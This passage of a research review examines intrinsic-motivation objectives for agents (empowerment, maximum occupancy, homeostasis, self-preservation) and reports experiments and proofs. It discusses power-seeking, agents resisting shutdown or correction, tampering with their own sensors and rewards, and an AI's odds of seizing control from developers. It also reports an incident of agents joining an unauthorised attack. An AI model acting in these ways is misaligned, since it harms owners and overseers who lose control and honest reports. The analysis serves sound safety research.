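Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, computed empowerment from camera images without an inverse model. Neural networks compress the images and action sequences into short lists of numbers, and training makes the later state depend linearly on the actions. Because this channel is linear, a standard algorithm can compute its capacity directly. With that capacity as its only reward, a simulated pendulum learned to swing up from hanging and balance upright, because small pushes from the top lead to the widest range of positions.

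### Having options and using them

Empowerment is a property of a state, not of a policy (a way of behaving). Salge and colleagues stress that the agent does not follow the action probabilities that achieve the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the maximising policy to score a state, not to predict what anyone in that state will do.

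Researchers train agents on empowerment in two ways, which can produce quite different behaviour. One agent computes the empowerment of the states within its reach and heads for the highest. Its reward there doesn't depend on whether it uses its options, so it may gather many without using them. Another agent receives the inverse-model reward and has to keep acting to earn it. If it always went north from the hall, π would be 1 and the reward would be zero. It gets its 2 bits only by varying its choice, which gives it an incentive to keep using whatever options it has. Belikov uses "empowerment maximisation" for policies that both approach the maximum in each state and visit states where the maximum is high.

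Both kinds of agent can get stuck. Belikov warns of an agent that settles beside a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to manipulate and responds immediately. In the flat, a remote control that reliably selects any of 100 television channels would provide 6.6 bits per press, more than three times what the hall offers, so the robot could stay in front of the television permanently. Such an agent may also fill a notebook with random symbols if it can read them back. Two agents that can exchange messages may similarly send each other arbitrary signals and receive predictable replies.

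Salge and colleagues accept that empowerment does not drive an agent to explore. An agent with high empowerment has no reason to learn more about its surroundings, even if it knows little about them. They also concede that an agent driven by empowerment will not seek a goal people want it to reach if that goal has low empowerment.

A robot absorbed in a remote control would often be harmless, but Belikov observes that when others compete for the same things, such an agent must either find new places with high control or defend the old one. As a remedy, he proposes giving the agent a limited energy supply. As its charge falls, its movements would become weaker and noisier, its empowerment would drop, and it would have to leave the remote control to recharge. He has proposed an experiment to test this but has no results yet.

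### Maximum occupancy

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) put an agent with five-step empowerment into a simulated four-room building with food in the corners. Every step used energy, but the risk of running out was not enough to make the agent explore widely. It went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source and visited only a small part of the building.

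Their own proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards the agent for the variety of the paths it will take through actions and states. The value of a state is

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′ | s, a) is the uncertainty about the resulting state. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. Empowerment subtracts uncertainty about the resulting state, whereas maximum occupancy adds it when β is above zero. The best policy under maximum occupancy stays partly random even when the agent knows its world perfectly.

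The reward doesn't explicitly include food or death, but the agent still has a reason to seek food and avoid death. An agent in a terminal state can only stay there, so both entropies are zero forever. An agent with nine equally likely moves receives a reward of about 2.2 per step (with natural logarithms, as in the original). If it could sustain that with γ = 0.99, its total discounted future reward would be about 220, and it would lose all of that by dying.

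The researchers compared their agent with reward-seeking agents, whose random behaviour they adjusted until both kinds survived equally long on average.

- In the building with four rooms, the maximum-occupancy agent stored energy, roamed through all four rooms and went almost straight to food when its reserves ran low. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time. A purely random walker starved early.
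- In a chase, the agent played a mouse that died if a cat caught it. It often lured the cat around an obstacle and then took the unguarded food, going clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. The mouse fled when it had plenty of energy and risked capture when it was close to starving.
- A cart balancing a pole swung the pole from side to side without letting it pass 36 degrees, where the trial would end. An agent with three-step empowerment kept the pole close to upright.
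- A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand, walk, jump and spin. When the researchers gave it an energy store and put food at a distance, it walked directly to the food, and wandered about afterwards.

In another simulation, the agent controlled a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β at 0, it left the fence open about half the time, and with β at 1, it almost always did. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. The formula may explain the behavior without altruism, because the pet's location was part of the agent's state, so a pet that roamed freely added to the entropy the agent was maximizing.

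These results are good evidence about what the objective rewards. In every experiment except the one with the four-legged robot, the researchers had the full rules of the simulated world and calculated the best policy directly, so imperfect learning cannot explain the behaviour. The results are weaker evidence about a machine that has to discover for itself what is fatal, because none of these agents learned continually. Avoiding death was also not unique to this objective, since agents given a reward of 1 for each step they survived avoided it too. The distinctive result is that an agent with no task can behave as if it had several, looking for food and deceiving a predator, only because these behaviours keep its future varied.

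### Does power-seeking follow from empowerment itself?

Most formal work on power-seeking treats it as instrumental, meaning that an agent gathers resources because they help it earn reward later. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that power-seeking can also follow directly from the drive for empowerment, even when power doesn't immediately increase reward.

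They start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment, weights each one by its prior probability and the evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected external reward. No computer could run it. A relative called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of planning through every possible future. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the distance between its predicted policy ζ and the optimal policy π\*, and rewrite the variational bound as

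variational empowerment = mutual information − distance between π\* and ζ

Existing results show that the gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's goes to zero as Self-AIXI learns, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. "Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment" concludes that a universal AI maximises empowerment, and that this leads to power-seeking.

The paper makes demanding but explicit assumptions: the agent's hypotheses must include the true environment with a probability above zero, computation and memory must be unlimited, and the agent must be able to approximate empowerment. It includes no experiments. Real machines meet none of these idealised conditions, but proofs about ideal agents can still be informative if the reasoning holds.

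Removing the distance makes the bound equal to the mutual information but does not increase the mutual information. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen, where the mutual information is 1 bit, and the distance is 0.6 bits. Variational empowerment is the difference, 0.4 bits. As the robot learns, the distance shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises to 1 bit. The robot now estimates its control more accurately, but it has no more control than before. It is still in the kitchen, although the hall next door offers 2 bits.

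The way the two policies enter the equation is also a problem. The variational bound needs an inverse model, which infers an action from what happened afterwards. Hayashi and Takahashi replace it with a product of ordinary policy probabilities, which depend only on what came before each action. For a single step, the policy can equal the inverse model only if the result reveals nothing about the action, in which case the mutual information is zero. A similar problem arises if the optimal policy always picks one best action, because a choice that never varies conveys no information.

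The convergence result also counts against the conclusion. In the limit, the agent behaves like AIXI, which maximises external reward. If it seeks power at that point, it does so because power helps it earn that reward, which is the instrumental explanation the argument was meant to go beyond.

A simpler claim still holds without AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one offering many possible actions and the other few. An agent built to seek high empowerment will choose the region with more control because its designers rewarded control, and the pendulum and grid agents make such choices on a small scale. Even here, Hayashi and Takahashi partly explain the preference by the chance to discover valuable strategies later, which is again an instrumental reason. So power-seeking can be intrinsic, but only in agents whose reward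 is empowerment or something close to it. The section on power discusses how far an agent's control over its own observations extends to control over people.

### Keeping a robot out of trouble

Robot engineers have used the same incentive to detect states from which a robot may not recover, without having to list those states in advance. A drone flying fast towards a wall can reach few future states, even while it is still undamaged, so a fall in its empowerment can signal the danger.

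Zhao and colleagues tried this with a ball that had to reach a goal on the other side of a thick wall. The ball could take a short route through a narrow tunnel or a longer route through a wide one. They rewarded it for reaching the goal and added its empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. As they increased the weight, the ball shifted to the wide tunnel and took longer to arrive. They report the routes but not the collision rates.

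*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) provides quantitative results. For a drone with known physics, its four-step method replaces the count of reachable observations with the volume of space the drone can reach within a set time.

1. Simulate many short flights from the drone's present position and speed.
2. Estimate the volume that contains the end points of the flights.
3. Subtract the volume that belongs to flights ending in a collision.
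4. Multiply the ordinary reward for approaching the target by log(c × remaining volume), where c is a safety setting.

Step 3 fixes the fault that made the staircase raise the study's score, because a crash no longer counts as an option. The logarithm turns negative when the remaining volume is less than 1/c, so with a smaller c the drone needs more room to avoid a negative value. Daubt and Redder then flew the trained drones through 100 simulated maps with passages of varying width.

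| Drone | Flights that succeeded | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No empowerment term | 82% | 6.56 s |
| c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The drone with c = 0.5 also spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the drone without the term, but its flight was about 16% longer. In most settings, the added safety is worth the longer flight. The comparison drone did get some signal of danger in training, because a collision ended the flight and stopped the reward. Still, Daubt and Redder tested only in simulation, ran no significance tests, and did not compare the method with other ways of making robots safe. If the horizon is too long, every simulated flight may end in a crash and the score is zero everywhere, while a very short horizon gives little information. Daubt and Redder set it to the time the drone needs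 to stop from full speed.

Others want to use empowerment to discourage particular moves. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes penalising any step into a low-empowerment state, first for a pendulum and then for a robot arm working around forbidden zones. He expects fewer safety violations and slower learning, but presents no results.

An empowerment term makes dangerous states less attractive but does not rule them out. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) takes a stricter approach that does not use empowerment. It counts a robot as safe, even when running fast near its limits, as long as there is a certified way back to a trusted recovery behaviour. This is the better model for machines that can injure someone, at least where engineers know the physics well enough to certify the way back.

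In the tunnel and drone experiments, a task reward set the destination, and the empowerment term only changed how the agent got there. The term measures only the robot's own freedom to move. Near a wall, rewarding that freedom also serves the owner's interests. But if the owner is trying to corner the robot to pick it up, the term rewards the robot for keeping an escape route open.

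## Homeostasis: rewarding internal balance

A homeostatic objective rewards an agent for keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, close to set values. Unlike curiosity and empowerment, it specifies how much is enough. A robot with this drive goes to the charger when its battery is low and gains nothing by staying there once the battery is full. Some researchers therefore consider it a safer drive. But the objective limits only the internal variables, not what the agent may do to keep them in balance.

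### From set values to rewards

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this biological idea into a reward that a learning algorithm can maximise. They wanted to explain animal behaviour, but their formulas work equally well for a robot. Each internal variable hᵢ has a set value hᵢ\*, and the drive D measures how far the variables are from their set values:

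D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here H is the list of all the variables, and n and m are numbers that control how steeply the drive rises. When every variable is at its set value, the drive is 0. The reward for a step can be the negative of the drive that follows it, −D(H_t+1), or the reduction in the drive:

r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_t+1)

Keramati and Gutkin use the reduction, and prove that an agent that maximises its discounted sum also keeps the discounted sum of its drives as low as possible. The two kinds of reward therefore lead to the same behaviour. For an agent that acts in steps, adding up the reductions gives

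r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the drives that come later. (This holds for a run that never ends. The two rewards value being switched off differently, as the section on self-preservation explains.)

The proof needs a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, regardless of how far the agent strays in between. Discounting also prevents the agent from gaining by going hungry in order to enjoy eating. With γ = 0.9, letting the drive rise by 1 gives a reward of −1 now, while bringing it back down one step later adds only 0.9 after discounting.

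### Enough charge, and too much

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and the robot in the flat has an empty battery and a set value of 10 units of charge. If its temperature is at its set value, the drive is the square of the missing charge, so the first unit of charge lowers the drive from 100 to 81, for a reward of 19. The table also gives the rewards for a robot that is 10 degrees too hot.

| Unit of charge | Reward at the right temperature | Reward when 10 degrees too hot |
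|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19 | 12.7 |
| 5th | 11 | 3.2 |
| 10th | 1 | 0.005 |
| 11th | −1 | −0.005 |
| 12th | −3 | −0.075 |

The tenth unit of charge is worth far less than the first, and charging beyond ten units reduces the robot's reward. Overheating makes each unit less valuable. A hot robot with nine units of charge would gain a reward of about 19 by cooling down one degree, so it should leave the charger. Keramati and Gutkin point to the same competition between needs in animals, where hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

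The gradual decline in reward depends on the choice of n and m. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance, and with a single need every unit up to the tenth earns exactly 1. Keramati and Gutkin get the decline by making n larger than m and m larger than 1. In both versions, the robot loses reward if it goes past the set value.

An agent with one continuous life also has to learn where the dangers are without running into them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that knew nothing at first and could move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. It started 30 units from its set value and, in a million trials, never went more than 40 units from it. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. Each step in the wrong direction made the next one less likely, so the agents were unlikely to take many before turning back.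 This is reassuring about dangers that an agent approaches gradually and can back away from, such as a battery slowly running down, but not about dangers like the staircase, where one wrong step is enough to cause harm.

### Preferring the familiar

Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive can also be read as surprise, −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding the animal in internal state H. A healthy body temperature is then the one an observer would expect. Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL) extends this idea from the body to everything the agent observes. In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020), the agent keeps a running estimate of which states it has usually been in. It receives more reward when a new state is more probable under that estimate, and then updates the estimate.

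If the robot has spent 60 of its first 100 steps in the hall, 30 in the kitchen and 10 in the study, it receives a reward of 0.6 for being in the hall and 0.1 for being in the study. Another step in the hall raises the hall's share to 61 in 101, so staying there increases the reward for staying. The robot also accounts for future changes in its estimate, and may accept an unfamiliar state now if that makes later states more familiar.

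No designer chooses a set value in SMiRL. The agent's own history supplies it, which is an important difference from homeostasis in the strict sense. (The word has other uses too: Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, call a bonus for familiar situations "homeostatic" although it is part of a curiosity reward.)

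Such an agent might sit still in a quiet flat. Berseth argues that natural surroundings don't allow this, because weather, predators and other agents keep disturbing any order. The experiments therefore used simulated worlds in which doing nothing leads to trouble.

- In *Tetris*, falling blocks fill the board unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. After 2,000 epochs (rounds of training), the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched an agent trained on the game's own score.
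- In two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, the agent learned to dodge the enemies' fireballs.
- A simulated two-legged walker at the edge of a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, which greatly reduced its chance of falling.
- On a treadmill, the walker learned to jump forward so that it stayed on for longer.

Berseth also tested Pathak and colleagues' curiosity method in these worlds. In *Tetris*, the curious agent built more and more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and its score got worse over time. In *Breakout*, by contrast, looking for new patterns had happened to score points. The curious agent also jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, finding as many ways to fall as it could. Which drive does better depends on the game's rules. The two can also work together, since adding curiosity to SMiRL improved the results on the treadmill.

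A set value learned from experience has both advantages and risks for safety. A robot that spends its first months in an empty flat will find visitors surprising, and it could increase its reward by keeping them out. The drive gives it a reason to control anything that behaves unpredictably, including people.

### The case for bounded needs

A common worry about powerful AI is that almost any goal without an upper limit gives the agent a reason to acquire more of everything. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all available resources into paperclips. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals avoid much of this problem. As Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta summarise the argument in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, each goal has a best range, so there is less at stake in any one of them and less reason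 to go to extremes. Too much food, for example, harms the health it is meant to support. An agent with several such needs also has to leave each one alone once it is satisfied and attend to the others.

In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the biologist Anthony Zador argues that in biological brains, a few wants keep lasting control over a much larger system for thinking, and that AI safety should copy this arrangement. He begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, then carried on when another urged it to. By Zador's definitions, the agents knew about the harm but didn't care about it, because a system knows about a harm if it contains some representation of it, and cares if that representation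 affects its behaviour.

A design needs both a want that firmly controls behaviour, which is Zador's point, and a limit on how much the agent wants, which is Pihlakas's. A firmly rooted want with no limit would be worse than a weak one, and a modest want provides little protection if further learning can override it. Hunger also controls an animal for the animal's own benefit, so designers who copied this arrangement could give a want firm control over behaviour but would still have to choose the right want.

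Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies satiation to desires that nobody intended an AI to have. For example, training might leave an AI with a desire for high scores, which developers could easily satisfy. The essay compares this to feeding people. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat.

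Redwood Research gives a condition under which an AI whose unintended wants are all cheap should not try to take control from its developers:

chance of success < U × trust

U is the fraction of what the AI could possibly get that the developers provide, and trust is the probability the AI assigns to them continuing to provide it. With U at 0.99 and trust at 0.95, the AI would need a chance of success above 94%. If trust falls to 0.5, a chance of just under 50% is enough. Satisfying an agent's need is therefore a good safeguard only while the agent expects the need to stay satisfied.

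The essay describes where satiation fails. If 90% of an AI's unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the easy part leaves the ambitious part to drive its behavior. Similarly, if a robot had both a homeostatic and an empowerment drive, only empowerment would direct it once its battery was full and its temperature was right. An agent whose only needs are satisfied also has no reason to do anything useful, which gives its operator a reason to keep those needs unmet. Redwood Research compares this to training a dog with food. A hungry dog obeys better, but only as long as obeying is the best way to get fed. If the trainer isn't looking, or someone has spilled a bag of dog food nearby, hunger makes the dog less obedient.

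### Reserves outside the body

The main objection to Pihlakas's argument is that a limit on an internal variable doesn't limit the means of controlling it. The robot loses reward if its battery goes above 10 units, but not for keeping spare battery packs in a cupboard. Suppose the power fails on one day in ten, independently of other days, and each pack covers one day without power. The robot has a 1 in 10 chance of needing a first pack, a 1 in 100 chance of needing a second because the power must fail two days in a row, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing a third. Each extra pack is worth much less than the one before, but it still has some value.

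So boundedness weakens the incentive to accumulate without removing it. A small drawback to each pack, such as the effort of fetching it, would stop the robot after two or three. The paperclip maximiser has no such stopping point, because its thousandth paperclip is worth as much as its first. This advantage shrinks if the agent is capable enough to gather reserves easily, or if it plans for long supply failures that a small stock would not cover. It might then prefer to control the supply itself, for example by stopping the owner from unplugging the charger.

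The formula rewards this kind of caution. Suppose the robot has 10 units and uses 2 a day. A socket that supplies 2 units every day keeps the drive at 0. A socket that supplies either 4 units or none, with equal chances, also averages 2 a day, but after the first day it leaves the robot 2 units too high or too low, and the drive is 4 in both cases. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent learned to stay in a compartment with a steady supply of energy rather than one with a riskier supply of the same average size.

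Agents can also learn to counter a disturbance before it occurs. In an older experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop disappeared over eight days because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same response.

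These simulations support the parts of the objection that say homeostatic agents value certainty and act before a need arises. But the agents couldn't store anything or take over their supply, so the simulations don't show how far an agent would go to meet its needs. The *Tetris* result comes slightly closer because that agent kept its world steady by changing it, although its reward was for familiarity rather than internal balance. The claim that a homeostatic agent would gather large reserves or take control of its surroundings is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

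### Competing needs and false readings

When several needs are unmet, the drive formula gives the most weight to the largest. That is sensible for an animal, but it weakens any need that a designer adds for other people's benefit. Suppose the robot has a second variable, noise, with a set value that lets the owner sleep, and the robot is currently 2 units too loud. With a full battery, becoming quiet earns a reward of 4. With an empty battery, it earns only 0.08, one-fiftieth as much, because the missing charge dominates the drive. This competition between needs is well established in animals, and the formula reproduces it. Whether it would make a robot dangerous depends on which needs the designer combines and how badly one of them can go unmet.

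A homeostatic agent can also satisfy its sensor instead of its need. In Keramati and Gutkin's full model, the animal works out its reward from taste and smell, before the food has had any effect on the body:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

where K̂ is the estimated effect of the food. They use this to explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. It also explains the appeal of sweeteners without calories, since the sweet taste makes the estimate too high. Keramati and Gutkin warn that their proof holds only when the estimate is right on average.

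A robot that could make its charge gauge read 10 would collect the full reward with an empty battery, but it would soon stop running. The risk is greater for needs that the robot can neglect without shutting down. If it measures its noise with a microphone, it could cover the microphone and make any amount of noise for years. The animal experiments are good evidence that reward follows the signal rather than the need, but they don't show an agent deliberately altering its own sensor.

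### Language models asked to keep a balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue a bounded goal when given one. It ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every test, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest test, the model had to keep one internal level near a target by choosing how many potatoes to eat. At each step the level changed by the amount eaten plus a random number between −5 and 3. Since the random changes averaged −1, eating about one potato per step was enough.

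Each model received 1 point per potato. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. After each step, it received the two scores separately, along with the full history of the run. Both models rarely failed to keep the level in range.

Another test had two such levels, each with its own target. The levels were independent and food was unlimited, so the models could have handled each one as before. Instead, both models repeatedly pushed one level far above its target, and sometimes stopped correcting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for 41 steps, then began to overeat for one, which ended 227 units too high. In another, it let an excess fall from 48 to 31, then started eating again, and the excess was 131 at the end.

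In the most extreme run, the amounts GPT-4o mini chose began to accelerate at step 31. It chose 15 units, then 20, 25 and 30, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it chose 325 at step 99. The level ended 10,978 units above its target. By then the model was earning at most a few hundred points per step for eating and losing more than 100,000 for the excess.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report a failure rate. They publish selected runs along with the raw data. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different steps and affect different levels. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but one could still count the runs that failed. Some runs succeeded to the end, but Pihlakas and colleagues report that once a model had begun to run away, it usually did not recover.

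A third test replaced the targets with two totals that the models were supposed to raise together. Each additional unit was worth less than the one before, and the models could add 10 units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Explicitly telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with 125 and 1,105.

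The test shows a simpler problem for the case for bounded needs, which is that a system can receive a bounded goal, pursue it competently for dozens of steps, and then behave as if the goal had no limit. Every one of these failures lowered the score, so they are not cases of a homeostatic agent gathering reserves to protect its balance. The two needs did not conflict, since eating for one took nothing from the other. The models also could not alter their readings, so the test has no bearing on false sensors.

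Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, which would fit a run that climbs in steps of five. Training may also have taught them to add scores together, so a gain in one makes up for neglect of another. An experimenter could test the copying explanation by hiding the history from them, since the current readings are enough to do the task. If the failures disappeared, copying would be the likely cause.

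The February 2026 revision of *BioBlue* still covers only these two models, which are now far behind the best. A related experiment suggests that stronger models may do better. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of language-model agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 months. GPT-4o-mini and several other models typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first harvest, and the stock collapsed within one or two months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half at first and kept the fishery going for the full year. Sharing fish is a different task from regulating two internal levels, so researchers still need to run the two-level test on newer models and count how many runs fail.

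## Self-preservation as a goal and as a by-product

Curiosity, empowerment and homeostasis can each give an agent a reason to keep running, although none of their formulas includes survival. Some designers instead write survival into the objective. A household robot of either kind might avoid stairs for years, and an observer could not tell from this which kind it was. But the two kinds would respond differently if their owner made it less rewarding to keep running, so an operator needs to know which kind they have.

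### Goal, means or accident

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives exact definitions of survival as a goal and survival as a means. An agent with survival as its goal maximises

E[ alive₀ + γ·alive₁ + γ²·alive₂ + … ]

where alive is 1 at every step on which the agent is running and 0 afterwards. An agent for which survival is only a means maximises the usual sum of rewards for something else, such as mopping, and stays alive because it can't collect them once it is off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) interprets shutdown avoidance in tests of language-model agents in this second way, and cautions that it doesn't mean the systems want to survive.

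An agent can also keep running longer as a by-product of pursuing something else. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring room with the highest one-step empowerment may stay in the hall and so never fall down the stairs. It would also stay there if the owner fitted a trapdoor that opened after an hour, because one-step empowerment doesn't account for events that far ahead. Similarly, the curious game-playing agents avoided dying because restarting the game offered little novelty.

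Moving the danger, as with the trapdoor, shows whether a robot was surviving by accident, provided it has had a chance to learn where the danger now is. The owner can then test whether survival is a goal or a means by offering the robot a single reward followed by permanent shutdown. The mopping robot earns 1 per step, so with γ = 0.9 the rest of its run is worth 10. If the owner offers 20, a robot that survives in order to collect reward accepts, while a robot with survival as its goal refuses any offer because reward adds nothing to its count of steps alive.

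In many designs, self-preservation would be partly a goal and partly a by-product. If the designer had added a bonus of 0.5 for every step alive, the rest of the run would be worth 15, and the robot would turn down any offer below that. The difference between the smallest offer it would accept and the 10 it would lose in mopping rewards measures how much it values survival for its own sake. This assumes that the robot understands the offer and expects the owner to keep to it.

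Altman warns that agents with self-preservation as a goal and agents that show it only as a by-product behave alike in most surroundings, and proposes a statistical test for a hidden pattern in records of their behaviour. The test encodes each record with a small neural network and computes an entropy from the network's hidden units. On a 10-by-10 grid with a goal and a shutdown trap, it separated the two kinds perfectly, using 30 runs of each. On a 50-by-50 grid the difference almost vanished, and in a simulated corridor it had the wrong sign. The test also wrongly flagged as survival-seeking 40% to 75% of runs by agents built to mimic survival-seekers. Two agents with identical records would get identical scores, so the test can't separate agents that behave identically, though changing their surroundings can.

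### Agents that can edit what they see

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what highly capable agents would do if they could tamper with their own inputs, and if their surroundings could rewrite their programs. The agents' planning is modelled on AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, but they differ in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

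The agent tampers with its observations through an imaginary device called the delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives only the result. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The robot in the flat would have an equivalent if it could rewrite the software between its camera and its learning program.

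| Agent | What it counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward in its observations, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeker | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces a stream that is easy to predict |
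| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Mostly leaves it alone |

An agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to try using it. Suppose the reward-seeker assigns probability p to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ per step from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Ignoring it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes a perfect reward of 1 per step if there is no box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

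The goal-seeker will try the box at a much lower chance of success, because its score halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the box is worth trying once the chance that it works reaches 1 in 128.

The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box, because its own program's output carries no information about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended. But it would still count noise as knowledge. In their model, each possible world is a deterministic program, so every coin toss rules out all the worlds in which the coin lands on the other side. The agent could therefore keep tossing coins for as long as it ran.

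### Death as a change of program

So far the agents can use the box at no risk. Ring and Orseau then place each agent's program inside its world, where other things can read and change it. They count an agent as dead when its program changes so that it no longer pursues its objective. An engineer who replaced the robot's drive would therefore kill the agent, even if the robot kept running.

Learning doesn't count as death in this model, because the program takes the agent's whole history as input and can respond to new experience without itself changing. When a neural network changes its own weights each time it learns, it is much harder to distinguish learning from becoming a different agent.

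Ring and Orseau define a pure survival agent, which scores 1 at every step on which its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. This goal makes the agent too cautious. They describe a world in which one action deletes the agent's program for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers such a world likely enough, it never tries that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would not find out.

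They then show that a reward-seeker can turn into this survival agent. The argument covers a special case with three conditions.

1. The reward-seeker's program can change only into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0.
2. The box can alter the reward without hiding anything else, so the agent can still see danger coming.
3. The agent already knows how its world works.

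While its program is intact, the reward-seeker sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton replaces the program, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, and the survival agent's score is defined the same way. Because both agents also look equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

This argument depends mostly on the box. Without it, the reward-seeker might earn 0.3 per step in one place and 0.9 in another, and would accept some danger to reach the better one. With the box, it can get full reward anywhere, so only its survival still affects its score. A homeostatic robot that had learned to fake its charge gauge would be in much the same position, with only its control of the gauge left to protect.

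The prediction-seeker also ends up close to a survival agent, but it has to replace its observations with predictable ones, so it cannot see threats. Whenever it looks at the real world, it risks prediction errors. The goal-seeker cannot see threats for the same reason. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state in which to use the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

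The knowledge-seeker is not just a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this with a simpler related agent that scores 1 each time an observation differs from its prediction. If something rewrites its program, the agent receives only a predictable 0, so it can score only while intact. Staying intact isn't enough, though, because the agent also has to find something it can't predict. It protects its program because a rewritten agent would stop choosing actions that lead to knowledge, which makes survival a means for this agent. It might risk its program for a large enough discovery, whereas the survival agent would take a risk only to avoid a greater one.

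A knowledge-seeking agent has no incentive to deceive itself about the world, but it still has an incentive to prevent changes to its program. Ring and Orseau recommend this kind of agent as perhaps the best basis for a general artificial intelligence because it would not deceive itself. They don't consider what it would do to people who prevented it from learning something.

None of these agents could run on a real computer. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most are not fully proved. They suggest that real reward-seekers could behave just like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". This suggestion goes well beyond a case with two possible programs and an agent with nothing left to learn.

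### The sign of the reward

When an agent's program changes, something is still running afterwards, but death ends all observations and actions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study death in this sense in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They noticed that AIXI can already represent it, because the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.6 to seeing the hall and 0.3 to seeing the study, the missing 0.1 can stand for the chance that there will be no next observation.

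They prove that an agent with such a model behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Nobody chose that number for its effect on behaviour, but the effect is large. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The rest of its run is worth

0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

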